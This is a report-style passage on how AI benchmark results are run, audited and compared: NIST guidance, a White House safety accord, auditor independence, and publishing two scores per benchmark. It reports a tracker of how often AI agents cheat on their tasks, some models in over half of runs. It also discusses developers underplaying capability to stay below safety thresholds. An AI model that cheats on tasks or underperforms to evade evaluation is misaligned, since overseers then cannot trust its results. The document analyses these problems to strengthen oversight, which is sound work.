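Reuel and colleagues argue that coordination problems "are not solved by adding another standard in isolation." So far, governments have mostly written guidance, which is looser than a standard.

In the United States, the main document is AI 800-2, NIST's draft on automated benchmark evaluations. NIST took comments on it until 31 March 2026 and doesn't appear to have published a final version. In the draft, NIST asks testers to decide what they want to find out and then choose benchmarks that fit. A companion report, AI 800-3, covers the statistics, and NIST found that the method in it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

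This advice lets each developer choose the scaffold and budget, and international guidance on agents is even less detailed. NAAIMES (2026), the July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, excludes agentic tests, although many of its practices also apply to them. For questions such as scaffold design, it refers readers to NIST's draft and an example protocol from METR, among others.

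The best-known international standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, dates from 2023. It covers how an organisation manages its AI work but doesn't specify how to run or report a capability benchmark.

The US government has a common procedure for benchmarking models' advanced hacking abilities, but an executive order classifies it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The threshold that decides which models the order covers is also secret, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Secrecy makes it harder to train a model for the test, but it also keeps outsiders from using the procedure to compare two companies' models.

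### What the White House accord asks for

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent auditor to assess whether those controls work, and a board committee to evaluate the resulting reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The controls should monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments.

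In December, each company agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and to have "minimum internal standards" for its technical controls by 31 January 2027, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

None of these deadlines concerns a shared way of running tests, and the internal standards can differ between companies. An auditor could confirm that a company follows its own testing procedure without making its scores easier to compare with a rival's. The signatories left open the possibility of turning the steps into law later.

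President Trump told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Competitors can police each other in MLPerf, the family of hardware benchmarks, because they see one another's code and logs. The announced deadlines don't require OpenAI and Anthropic to show each other how they test their models.

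### The case against a fixed procedure

A stricter standard would specify the prompt, scaffold and budget for each benchmark. The simplest objection is that it would go out of date, perhaps as quickly as OpenAI's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro did.

Developers would also train for a standard test procedure. If every published coding score had to come from one scaffold, they would train their models to use that scaffold's tools, and scores would rise faster than the models' usefulness to people who use other tools.

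Until companies did so, the standard would underrate models built for other tools, as the Center for AI Safety's shared scaffold did with GPT-5.4 nano.

These objections apply mainly to rules about how to test, and much less to rules about what to report. The token limit, the tools and the number of trials are worth knowing for any benchmark, so a reporting rule can outlast the benchmarks it covers. It also leaves developers free to use their own tools. STREAM already takes this approach for chemical and biological tests. But a reporting rule has the same weakness as a shared record, because a reader who knows that two setups differ still can't tell how the scores would compare if the setups were the same.

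### Crash tests and company accounts

Benjamin Arnav, who documented the changing setups behind SWE-bench Verified scores, proposes that outside auditors run the benchmark for every score a company releases. Arnav compares these auditors to financial auditors and to Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and publishes star ratings.

Outside AI testers could work like car safety testers or like financial auditors. Euro NCAP tests cars under its own protocol, which it revises every few years, so five-star ratings given ten years apart aren't directly comparable. A financial auditor instead takes accounts the company has prepared and checks samples of them against accounting rules that other companies also follow.

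A crash-test programme for AI would produce comparable scores if it ran every developer's model in the same setup. A programme modelled on financial auditing would be cheaper, since the auditor could rerun a few of the tests in each launch table and inspect the logs for the rest. But it would need an equivalent of accounting rules, which developers don't have for benchmarks. If six companies hire six auditors and each auditor picks its own scaffold, the audits may make the scores more trustworthy without making them more comparable.

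### Testers already at work

NIST has started a testing programme, AITE, that resembles the speech recognition tests it organised in 1987. The programme runs models on blind test data, and anyone may submit a model that meets its criteria and works with its interface, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Participation is voluntary, and the first of four phases accepts only a limited number of outside models. NIST has warned against reading too much into the early results, because the first version has few datasets and tasks. The common interface may also put some models at a disadvantage, as OpenAI's Chat Completions format did with MiniMax's M2.

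Another part of NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models before their release. In May 2026 it added Google, Microsoft and xAI to its existing partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI can therefore run the same tests on unreleased models from five companies. But the work concerns national security, so the public may see little of it.

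Government institutes from several countries have also tested agents together. Seah and colleagues described a joint exercise in 2026 that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. It mainly aimed to improve testing methods and wasn't meant to rank developers.

Gray Swan, a security startup, publishes a ranking called the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Launched in December 2026, it tests agents from many developers on the same 25 scenarios and records how often they cheat on their tasks.

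| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, small gaps between models mean little. If every scenario has the same number of runs, a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. The gap between Astra and Fable could therefore come from a single scenario. Grok must have cheated in at least 13 scenarios to reach 50.9%, so its position is much harder to attribute to the choice of scenarios.

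The two Google models' cheating rates are almost 55 points apart, far more than the gap between the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A buyer who judged either model by Google's average would misjudge it. Launch tables are unlikely to have shown these differences, because developers seldom report their rivals' cheating rates.

### What stands in the way

The cost of outside testing depends on how small a difference the auditor wants to detect. OpenAI's Astra tables have 40 rows. Suppose each row is a benchmark with 500 tasks, and each attempt at a task costs $1 on average (an invented price). Based on Bjarnason and colleagues' estimate, detecting a 2-point gap would take nine runs, or 180,000 attempts, and cost $180,000 per model. Detecting a 1-point gap would take 36 runs and cost $720,000. OpenAI could easily pay that, but a non-profit that covers every major release could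 not. The auditor could save most of the money by rerunning only a sample of the scores.

Auditors also need access well before launch, since a careful measurement can take a week or two and late scores will miss most of the news coverage. If the benchmark is secret, the auditor usually has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where the developer could keep them. A contract can forbid this, but the auditor would struggle to check that the developer complied.

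It is harder to keep auditors independent when companies choose them, as they do under the accord, because an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from an accreditation requirement, but the question is a good one. Paying auditors from a common fund and having a public body assign them would weaken their incentive to please a client.

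The tested model may also differ from the released one. Developers can give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. These versions are the right ones for testing what a model can do, but the results don't show how much dangerous help the released version gives.

A company can also change a model after the test, before or after launch. Testers can check for this by repeating part of the test through the public service, much as crash testers can buy a car from a dealer. CAISI's agreements allow it to assess models after release. A repeat test on a few hundred tasks would catch a large change, but could not distinguish a change of one or two points from random variation.

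### Two scores for one benchmark

Arnav's compromise between a fixed setup and the developer's own is to publish a score from each, as OpenAI did for o3-mini.

Suppose that two invented models have these scores on a coding benchmark:

| | Standard setup | Developer's best setup |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 72% |
| Model B | 64% | 66% |

A company that plans to build its own coding agent should start with the standard scores, which favour model B. A customer who wants a finished product from the developer should look at the best scores, which favour A, as long as the developer got them with tools it sells. Researchers who track progress over several years need standard scores from the same version of the setup.

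Safety decisions need a different combination of scores. If A's developer wants to release it on the grounds that it is weaker than B, a model already judged safe, the cautious comparison sets A's best score against B's standard score. A scores 72% against B's 64%, so the comparison does not show that A is weaker. If the roles are reversed, B fails too, with 66% against A's 60%. Neither developer can use the other's model to skip a fuller assessment, although either could have picked a column in which its own model looked weaker.

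For a fixed capability threshold, a safety team should use the highest score anyone has obtained. That isn't always the developer's figure. The Center for AI Safety, for example, got a higher score for Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro than the developer did. If a company puts little effort into elicitation to stay below a threshold, a standard score measured by an outsider sets a minimum that the company can't dismiss. A legal threshold could apply whenever either score exceeds it.

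Publishing two scores has some of the weaknesses of a fixed procedure. Somebody still has to choose the standard setup and keep it current, and developers can train for it. Journalists will probably quote the higher score. Because the highest score among many setups is partly due to luck, the developer should also report how many setups it tried, or the score from a fresh run of the best one.

A second score adds little on tests such as GPQA Diamond, where the setup hardly matters. The extra expense makes more sense for agentic benchmarks.
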